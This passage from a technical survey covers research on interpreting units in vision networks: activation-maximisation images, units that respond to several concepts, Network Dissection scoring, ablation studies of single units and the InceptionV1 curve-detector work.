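This realism makes the pictures harder to interpret. If a unit detects only an ear, a generator trained on whole animals may add the rest of the head, and the viewer cannot tell which part the unit required. The amount of constraint is therefore a compromise. Unconstrained images are noise that the unit would never encounter in practice, while the strongest constraint allows only real photographs, in which the ears and the grass are again hard to separate.

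### A face unit seen through a webcam, and DeepDream

Yosinski and colleagues studied a network almost identical to AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Besides the artificial images, they published a program that displays every channel's activations live while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. In the fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, the nine training images that most strongly activated channel 151 all showed human faces. The channel also responded to a cat's face in the live display and to lions' faces in photographs. It kept responding when the size, pose or lighting of the face changed. ImageNet has no class for faces, although many of its photographs contain them.

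Channel 2 in the same layer responded most to dog faces, but also to the flowers on a blanket. Its nine strongest images contained no flowers, and neither did the deconvolution projections made from them, but the artificial images partly showed the flowers. Yosinski and colleagues also found detectors for text and fruit in the fourth and fifth layers, which surprised them because a network could have spread each of these over many channels. They added that not every channel corresponded to a natural part. They hand-picked the printed examples from several layers for being diverse and easy to interpret, so we can't judge from them how common such channels are. They also published images for every channel.

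Some of the pictures of whole classes had structure extending over more than 100 pixels, such as the body of a beetle. Blurring and the other operations act on single pixels or small neighbourhoods and contain no information about beetles. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the classifier's weights hold a good deal of information about how parts fit together. The classifier might have learned less, because spots alone could be enough to distinguish jaguars from other animals, and an image that maximises "jaguar" could then have been a sheet of spotted fur.

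In 2015 a team at Google, including Mordvintsev and Olah, used the same technique for DeepDream, which became known for its art. According to Olah and colleagues, DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer instead of the activation of a chosen unit. The gradient of a² is 2a, so a unit with an activation of 3 changes the image three times as strongly as a unit with an activation of 1, other things being equal. When the starting image is a photograph, anything that faintly activates a unit becomes more pronounced, which activates the unit more, and the effect repeats. A DeepDream picture suggests what a layer detects, but it does not show which unit produced which part. The team also introduced random shifts, which most later versions of activation maximisation kept.

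### When one unit responds to several kinds of thing

An image with the highest possible activation can still give a misleading account of a unit. Imagine a unit that outputs the larger of two scores, one for cats and a slightly weaker one for cars. Describe an image by the amount of cat in it, c, and the amount of car, k, and let

a(x) = max(c, 0.9k).

As in the work of Erhan and colleagues, the program keeps the norm of the image fixed, here with c² + k² = 100. If the starting image contains equal amounts of both, c and k are each about 7.1, and the scores are 7.1 for cat and 6.4 for car. Only the larger score affects the output, so adding a little cat raises the activation and adding a little car doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore 1 for c and 0 for k. Each step adds cat, and the rescaling then removes some of the car. The search ends with a pure cat, at c = 10 and k = 0, and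 an activation of 10. A pure car would have scored 9, but the image doesn't show this.

A different start, such as c = 6 and k = 8, can find the car. The car score is then higher, at 7.2, and the search ends at a pure car. But a researcher who tries several starts and keeps only the image with the highest activation will discard the car image.

Photographs can reveal that the unit also responds to cars if the researcher looks beyond those with the strongest activations. Suppose 1,000 photographs of cats have activations spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 1,000 of cars have activations spread evenly from 0 to 9. The strongest 100 photographs are then all cats, but between 8 and 9 there are about 100 cats and 111 cars. Looking at only the nine strongest images would miss the cars, just as it missed the flowers for channel 2 in Yosinski and colleagues' network.

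Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, made the starting images from photographs. For an output unit, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class and recorded the 4,096 activations each one caused in a late layer. They reduced each set of activations to two numbers and used these to group the photographs into ten clusters. Then they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and ran activation maximisation from each average. In the toy case, one search would start from an average cat and another from an average car, so both would succeed.

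For the "grocery store" unit, the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front viewed from the car park. The images looked more natural than earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues argued that a single search starting from random pixels often produces fragments of different kinds of image in different places, such as red and green peppers. For each unit in the middle of the network, they clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most, and reported that units in higher layers responded to more varied things. But they chose the number of clusters in advance, so ten pictures don't show that a unit responds to ten kinds of thing. Some of the variety also comes directly from the starting images.

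Olah and colleagues wanted variety without choosing the starting images. They optimised several images at once and added a diversity term, which lowers the total when the images resemble each other. To measure resemblance, they calculated how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j).

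G adds up over positions, so moving a cat to another corner of the image barely changes G. The diversity term is minus the sum, over all pairs of images, of the cosine similarity between their G tables. Cosine similarity is 1 for tables with the same proportions and 0 for tables with nothing in common.

In the toy case with two images, let λ be the weight of the diversity term. Two identical cats score 10 + 10 − λ, and a cat and a car, if their similarity is 0, score 10 + 9. The program chooses the cat and the car if λ is greater than 1. With three images, too high a λ causes errors. A cat, a car and a second cat score 29 − λ. Replacing the second cat with something unrelated that scores only 4 gives a total of 23, so the program draws the unrelated thing if λ is greater than 6. Olah and colleagues saw this kind of error in practice, when the diversity term sometimes made irrelevant details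 such as eyes appear.

Varied images can correct a wrong guess about a unit even when it responds to a single subject. For unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, one optimised image had two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Unit 9 in layer 5a responded to several types of ball. Unit 55 in layer 4e was more puzzling, because its images showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed the idea of optimising a batch of images that differ as much as possible, and used it to find out which changes to an image don't affect a unit's response.

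### Vision transformers and newer methods

Many newer vision networks are transformers, which divide an image into square patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them instead of sliding small filters across the image. Activation maximisation needs only a gradient, so it also works on transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied one procedure to both types of network, including their intermediate layers. Getting clear pictures from larger networks has been harder.

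One widely used solution is MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023. It fixes the strength of every wave at its average in real photographs and optimises only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. Speckle cannot take over the image because the program cannot strengthen the fine waves. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) says that the method scales to the largest vision models, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO pictures of units inside vision transformers. In December 2025, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* used it to picture groups of units behind a classifier's decision.

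But fixing the strengths of the waves does not limit how often an ear appears in the picture, and repetition is a common fault in these images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes the image produce activations like those of real photographs instead of maximising the activation. For each channel in a few chosen layers, it sorts the activations at all positions and compares them with the sorted activations from reference photographs. For example, an ear channel might have the activations 0, 0, 0, 9 at four positions in a photograph with one ear. After sorting, an image with the ear elsewhere (9, 0, 0, 0) matches perfectly, while an image covered in ears (9, 9, 9, 9) matches badly. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit. This helps to keep out incidental features, such as the grass in most photographs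 of animals.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on pictures of whole ImageNet classes. They gave the pictures to CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, and counted how often it chose the correct class. "Fourier" in the table is Olah and colleagues' wave method. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the other two are transformers.

| Correct class chosen by CLIP (per cent) | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
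|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The gap is very large, and VITAL's pictures also did best in a study with 58 people. But the comparison favours VITAL, because its reference photographs came from the class that CLIP had to name. A picture made to resemble photographs of candles will probably look like a candle, whatever the network has learned about candles. For a single unit, the references are the image patches that activate it most, so VITAL could miss the cars in the toy case for the same reason that the photographs that activate the unit most do.

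Researchers now often choose a direction instead of a single unit as the target. They find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *SALVE* (2025) visualises such directions with the older remedies of random transformations and penalties on the size of pixel values and on total variation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, by Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), visualises directions in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images instead of classifying them. A single channel gave a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, while many of the learned directions gave clearer pictures. For one direction, the optimised images showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The real images that activated it had no object or texture in common, only a composition along that diagonal,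 which would have been difficult to spot without the optimised images. The two researchers compared the pictures by eye because the field still has no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is. They also had to start each search from an image generated with the chosen channel or direction turned up, because every search in their tuning tests that started from something else ended in noise.

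*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that directions in the early layers of a transformer are often active in only one or a few patches of an image. A whole photograph then shows little about what activates them, so the paper displays the most active patches instead.

The pictures can also exaggerate what a unit responds to. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. The images for the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces, had face-like features. But they raised the predicted activity to about four times the level for a photograph of a face, so Bladon and Bent described them as "adversarial super-stimuli" rather than typical examples of what the region responds to.

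Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed drawing a sample of realistic images instead of looking for the one with the highest activation. In their scheme, the probability of drawing an image x is proportional to

p(x) × e^(β × a(x)),

where p(x) is how common such an image is among natural images and β controls how strongly the sample favours high activations. If cats and cars are equally common in the toy case, and each pure image counts once, β = 1 gives the cat a weight of e¹⁰ and the car e⁹. About 73 per cent of the sample would be cats and 27 per cent cars. With β = 5, fewer than 1 per cent would be cars, so the choice of β still matters. They tested the method on directions in DINOv3, a recent vision model, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to supply p(x). The pictures therefore also depend on what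 the diffusion model has learned about natural images.

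## 2013 to 2020: counting the detectors and testing whether single units matter

Most early studies named units by eye, which is slow for a network with thousands of them. From 2016 onwards, researchers scored units automatically against photographs in which people had outlined objects and their parts. This let them count many more detectors and answer sceptics who doubted that single units were meaningful or that a network depended on them.

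### Scoring a unit against outlines

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the MIT group's automatic count. The group merged several image collections into one, with 1,197 labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the images have labels for individual pixels, and a pixel can have more than one label. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

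The method scores each unit in five steps.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of these positions, and use it as a cut-off.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the cut-off.
4. For each label, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. These counts are totals over all the images with labels of that kind. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
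5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and accept it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose there is only one photograph, in which the unit's response covers 200 pixels, a dog's ear covers 150, and the two overlap by 50. Together they cover 200 + 150 − 50 = 300 pixels, so the IoU is 50/300, or 0.17. The unit easily passes as an ear detector, although three quarters of its response lies outside the ear and it misses two thirds of the ear. With the same two areas, an overlap of 14 pixels would be enough to pass, since 14/336 is 0.042.

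The threshold is lenient but well above chance. A unit's response always covers 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If a label applies to 1 per cent of pixels, a response that fell at random would have an IoU of about 0.003. To reach 0.04, about 12 per cent of the response has to fall on the labelled pixels, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The score also depends on how much of the images the label covers. If eyes covered only 0.01 per cent of the pixels, even a unit that marked every eye would have an IoU of at most 0.02, because most of its response would fall elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more informative than the count for any one of them.

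People checked the labels by looking at the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and saying whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted the automatic label in 71 per cent of votes, compared with 91 per cent for human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The method can only find concepts in its list. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

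### How many objects and parts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without labels for the objects in them. This version of the method covered 1,825 concepts, which were outlined by a separate program rather than by people. The method marked the top 1 per cent of each unit's activations and kept the 0.04 threshold. The table shows, for each of two layers with 512 units, how many different concepts had at least one matching unit.

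| Concepts with a matching unit | Two layers before the last (conv5_1) | Last convolutional layer (conv5_3) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts of objects | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

The number of parts was highest in conv5_1 and the number of objects in conv5_3, as one would expect if the network builds objects out of parts. Some concepts, such as heads and airplanes, had several units.

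One of the airplane units, number 150, had an IoU of 0.09. The scene labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had never seen, by counting an image as an airplane whenever the unit's activation exceeded a fixed threshold. Its accuracy, averaged equally between airplanes and everything else, was 85.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This is stronger evidence than the IoU that the unit detects airplanes, because it had to distinguish them from hundreds of other kinds of object in photographs from a different source.

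The detectors a network learns depend on its training. Zhou and colleagues found more detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

They also followed individual units during training. One unit in a scene network detected roads before it detected cars, and another detected roads before airplanes. When they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 117 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer changed concept. In most cases the old and new concepts looked alike, with a similar shape for 47 units, a similar texture for 31 and a similar colour for 18. One unit, for example, switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, unit 759 of layer 4e responded to both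 white ellipsoids and jets. These cases suggest that a unit may respond to a visual property that is not part of its label.

### Filters that cover a part but also respond elsewhere

The most direct evidence on ears and eyes comes from Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari's *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016). They tested whether the filters of an AlexNet could locate 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a cat's ear or a bicycle's wheel. The network was trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect 20 kinds of object, without any labels for parts.

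The researchers made the test easier for the filters in several ways. They cropped each photograph to the object, so a filter could not respond to the background, and used photographs from the network's own training set. For each filter and part, they trained a small program to turn the filter's activations into a box around the part. They also searched for the combination of filters that detected the part best. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.4, which is ten times the threshold in Network Dissection.

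They scored the filters by average precision, which is 100 per cent for a detector that finds every instance of a part and ranks them all above its false alarms. The results for heads, ears and eyes in the last convolutional layer were as follows.

| Average precision (per cent) | Best single filter | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Cat's ear | 17.5 | 20.3 |
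| Horse's ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cat's eye | 4.3 | 5.6 |

Cat's eyes did somewhat better in earlier layers, but never above 12 per cent. The network had fairly good detectors for heads, weak ones for cats' ears, and hardly any for eyes. Larger parts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and average precision. Wheels were an exception, scoring well despite being fairly small. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues covered up each part in turn and found that wheels were also very important for recognising the vehicle.

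For 34 of the 105 parts, a combination of filters had an average precision above 30 per cent, which the researchers called a generous threshold. The number rose to 71 when they ignored false alarms and only required the filters to find more than half of the instances. For many parts, some filters responded to most instances but also to many other things.

In a second test, people looked at only the ten images of each kind of object that most strongly activated a filter. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a filter, up from 34. Even so, only 7 per cent of the filters, on average, responded consistently to a part of a given kind of object, and most showed no consistent pattern. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggested that these parts might share a property that people do not notice.

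The deeper VGG-16 did slightly better than AlexNet, averaging 26.1 per cent over all the parts compared with 24.2. Training on object detection made little difference, since an AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs averaged 23.2 per cent. One trained on scenes averaged 18.1. A network could therefore develop most of its ability to locate parts from labels for whole photographs.

### Single units and random directions

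Even when a unit responds to a clear subject, a random combination of units might do so too. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions, which give every unit in the layer a random weight. They used a network trained on handwritten digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and looked at the images with the highest values for each unit and each random direction.

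The image sets for single units and for random directions both seemed to have themes. For the digits, one unit responded to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded to a round stroke at the top. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual units. If they were right, researchers who had named single units could have picked any mixture of units and found a theme to name.

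But their evidence was a few rows of images that they judged by eye, and the test may be too easy. Images with very high values in the same direction often have similar activations overall, so they may look alike whatever the direction is. Similar images are even less surprising with handwritten digits, because there are only ten kinds.

Zhou and colleagues tested the claim with IoU scores. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces the 256 activations with 256 mixtures of them. For an example with two units, let e be the activation of an ear unit and w that of a wheel unit. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

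r₁ = 0.71e + 0.71w and r₂ = −0.71e + 0.71w.

A picture with an ear (e = 10, w = 0) has the new values 7.1 and −7.1, and a picture with a wheel (e = 0, w = 10) has 7.1 and 7.1. The first new value is the same for both pictures, so it can't be used to distinguish ears from wheels. But the rotation loses no information, because 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂ gives back e. The next layer already computes weighted sums, so it can undo the rotation.

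The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original. It would have matched about as many if random directions were as meaningful as units. As the researchers gradually rotated the layer, the number of matches fell. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number dropped in both.

The rotation hardly affected the network's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotated one from scratch, and the network reached 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Since a network with far fewer nameable units can classify scenes about as well, the task alone doesn't explain why the units line up with concepts. One likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats single units differently from other directions.

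The experiment also helps to explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. For heads, the images that activated one random mixture most strongly looked very consistent, but over the whole collection the mixture matched heads less well than a single unit did. The number of mixtures that still passed the lenient threshold, about a fifth of the original number, also suggests how many matches that threshold allows for directions with no special role.

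Random directions are a weak baseline, though. A carefully chosen direction might still match ears better than any unit does, as one would expect if networks store features in superposition.

### What a network loses without a unit

A unit can match a concept without being important to the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a team at DeepMind tested this with a selectivity index,

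(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 has an index of 0.8. A unit that is active for only one class has an index of 1.

The team switched off units one at a time in three networks and measured how much worse each network became. On handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from switching it off was 0.095. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, switching off selective units did no more damage than switching off unselective ones.

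Other experiments suggested a reason, which is that networks that do well on new photographs depend less on single units. The team trained some networks on photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy much faster than ordinary ones as the team switched off more units. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new photographs also tolerated the loss of units better than the five that did worst. The team concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them, or making images that maximise their activation, could mislead researchers.

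But the index measures selectivity for a class, not for a feature such as an ear. The team pointed this out and said it was unclear whether the results applied to features. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects ears perfectly, with an average activation of 10 for cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 for the other six classes. Its index is only (10 − 3.3) / (10 + 3.3), or 0.5.

The index can also be high for a unit that hardly distinguishes the class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that a unit has the maximum index of 1 if a single image of a class activates it and no other image does. One unit in AlexNet had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

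The MIT group replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy hides the damage from switching off a single unit. They switched off a unit that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Switching off a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

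These are the most striking cases, but for more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit made at least one class lose over 10 points. With 365 classes, each unit's largest loss could be partly due to chance. The group therefore also removed random directions, and the largest losses were smaller than those from removing units. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class made that class lose more than 40 points on average, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

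The MIT group agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found it a good guide to the unit's largest effect on a single class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of both fields, reported a weaker relationship, with a correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

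Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had already measured how much removing filters lowered the score for each class of object. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters in the layer they studied contributed noticeably to a class's score. Removing those 9 lowered the score by 48.6 points from an average of 69.2, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. People had recognised 7 per cent of all the filters as part detectors, but 40 per cent of the important ones, so the network relied heavily on a small number of part detectors.

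Bau and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of this kind, on the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training photographs, then measured the effects of removal on new photographs. Each test had two possible answers, such as "ski resort" or "not a ski resort", so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

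| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7 |

Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units for the ski resort class as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 units for that class lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Across all classes, removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

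Units that were important to many classes matched concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. This helps to reconcile the two sides, because the DeepMind team measured class selectivity, which is a poor way to find concept detectors. A tree detector, for example, is useful for recognizing parks, ski resorts and many other scenes, so it is only modestly selective for any one class.

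Bau and colleagues also removed units from networks that generate images, where the effect is visible in the picture. In a network trained without labels to generate outdoor scenes with churches, they switched off 20 units that matched trees. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added a door where one made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky. This is unusually direct evidence that a group of units controls the thing it is named after. However, units in a generator help draw objects rather than detect them, so the result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers.

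Ablating a unit may have no effect if another unit does the same job, even though the network needs at least one of them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason why results from single units can mislead. It also points out that ablation shows only what a trained network relies on, not whether the network had to learn selective units.

The study tested the second question by adding a term to the training loss that raises or lowers class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the results as a reason to resist the intuitive appeal of single units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later reported that selectivity is important for learning at one stage, during the first passes through the training data.

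How much a single unit matters also depends on the training method. The MIT group trained a network with dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's channels at each training step. Removing any one unit of that layer then did much less damage, and fewer units matched a concept. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, also reduced the damage and the number of matching units. The DeepMind team found lower class selectivity in networks with batch normalisation.

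### Missed butterflies and false buses

Calling a unit an "object detector" suggests that it responds to most examples of the object and to little else. Gale and colleagues tested whether any unit meets this standard. They ran the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly, and recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers.

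One of the most selective units responded to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed a monarch, well above the 75 per cent that Zhou and colleagues had required in their 2014 study of scene networks. But the full set contained 1,241 monarch images. The other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly, and 72 of those did not activate it at all.

A lower cut-off finds more of the monarch butterflies but also admits many more other images. At the cut-off with the best balance between hits and false alarms, over 99 per cent of the images above it showed something other than a monarch. This figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because only about 1 image in 580 showed a monarch. A unit that responded to 90 per cent of the monarchs and 10 per cent of the other images would be quite selective, yet about 98 per cent of the images that activated it would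 still be false alarms.

Gale and colleagues then examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. One of the two VGG-16 units with the highest IoU, 0.15, had an average activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 53 showed buses, about 180 times as many as in a random selection, but the other 47 did not. In layer 4e of InceptionV1, 25 units were labelled as bus detectors. For several of them, including the one with the highest IoU, none of the 100 images that activated the unit most showed a bus.

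This result exposes a weakness in the 0.04 threshold, but the test is also strict. Gale and colleagues counted an image as a bus only if that was its ImageNet label, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of another picture would count as a false alarm. They also looked for units that detect whole categories, so a perfect ear detector would fail because it would respond to cats, dogs and foxes.

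They acknowledged that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. By one standard they considered reasonable, a detector should respond to most examples of the object, and most of the images it responds to should show that object. None of the units they examined came close to meeting this standard. They accepted that some units respond to unknown features more common in one category than in others, and that removing such units tends to impair recognition of that category most.

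Poor detectors can still be important, because a classifier combines many of them. Suppose four units each respond to 90 per cent of monarchs and 10 per cent of other images, and make their errors independently. If 1 image in 580 is a monarch, only about 2 per cent of the images that activate any one unit are monarchs, compared with 56 per cent of those that activate any three and 92 per cent of those that activate all four. Real units make related errors, so combining them helps less, but the example shows how removing an unreliable unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class.

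Single units match concepts much better than random directions do, and removing some of them makes the network worse at recognizing the classes one would expect. But an "ear unit" or "bus unit" is usually one source of evidence among several, and looking only at the images that activate it most strongly makes it seem more reliable than it is.

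## 2017 to 2021: ears built into dog heads, a unit for cats and cars, and units for themes

Network Dissection and the ablation studies covered whole layers of several networks, but gave each unit little more than a label or a score. In the same years, a group around Chris Olah, first at Google and then at the AI company OpenAI, studied the units of one network, InceptionV1, in much more detail. They also examined the weights between units to find out how the network builds, for example, a detector for dog heads from detectors for simpler things. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that they used InceptionV1 because its units seemed unusually meaningful, and that they did not yet know why. Units in a typical network may therefore be less meaningful than the findings from InceptionV1 suggest.

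### Features, circuits and universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims that they called speculative.

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and often to single units, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too. A circuit is a small part of the network, consisting of some features and the weights between them.
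3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

They deliberately stated the claims strongly, and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

The evidence for the first claim was mostly experience. After thousands of hours studying units, the group believed that a typical unit was understandable. This seems to conflict with the study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who found few consistent part detectors, but Olah and colleagues accepted any property a person could put into words, not just object parts. For example, one family of units responds to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge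 of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Nobody had thought to put this contrast on a list of concepts, and the units confused the group at first.

The third claim had the least support, and Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and the fine-against-smooth detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. Both are simple features from early layers, so the comparison is not evidence about ears or dog heads. Earlier researchers had found units in different networks whose activations rise and fall together, but Olah and colleagues did not think this was enough, because the activations of a unit for fur texture and a unit for dogs' bodies would also rise and fall together, although the units detect different things.

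### Ten units that detect curves

The group studied curve detectors most carefully. These lie somewhere between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

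*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that such a unit detects curves.

1. Images optimised to activate the unit show curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate it strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
3. Artificial drawings of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
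4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that activates the unit, its activation fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights leading into the unit amount to a sensible method for detecting a curve.
6. The later units that use it detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. A person who sets all the weights by hand, following the same method, gets a unit that behaves similarly.

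The first four treat the unit as a neuroscientist would treat a cell, and the last three depend on having every weight in the network. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) carried out most of the first four on unit 379. Its output before the ReLU averages about −200, and it is active in only 11 per cent of cases. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have mistaken it for a clock detector. To find out which part of each photograph mattered, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379 and made an image of the combined result. These images showed curves, such as the rim of the clock.

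Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The images with the highest activations were nearly all curves. But strong activations are so rare that, by the study's estimate, most of the images he would have called curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. Gale and colleagues had found the same pattern with monarch butterflies. Cammarata and colleagues attributed their own result partly to labelling errors, since faint curves are hard to judge and Cammarata began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of them.

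The researchers preferred to weight each activation by its size. An activation of 500 in 1 case out of 1,000 adds 0.5 to a unit's average output, as much as an activation of 10 in 1 case out of 20. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the output of unit 379. The other 45 per cent is a lot for a unit that is supposed to detect only curves. When they made images of what had activated the unit in those cases, many showed subtle curves that the labelling had missed. This check is not fully independent, because the images are built from features in the previous layer, which include simpler curve detectors.

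Drawings gave clearer results, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and their colour made little difference. To test whether it responded to any shape with roughly the right orientation, the researchers also drew two straight lines meeting at an angle. These activated the unit somewhat when one of the lines lay along the preferred curve, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

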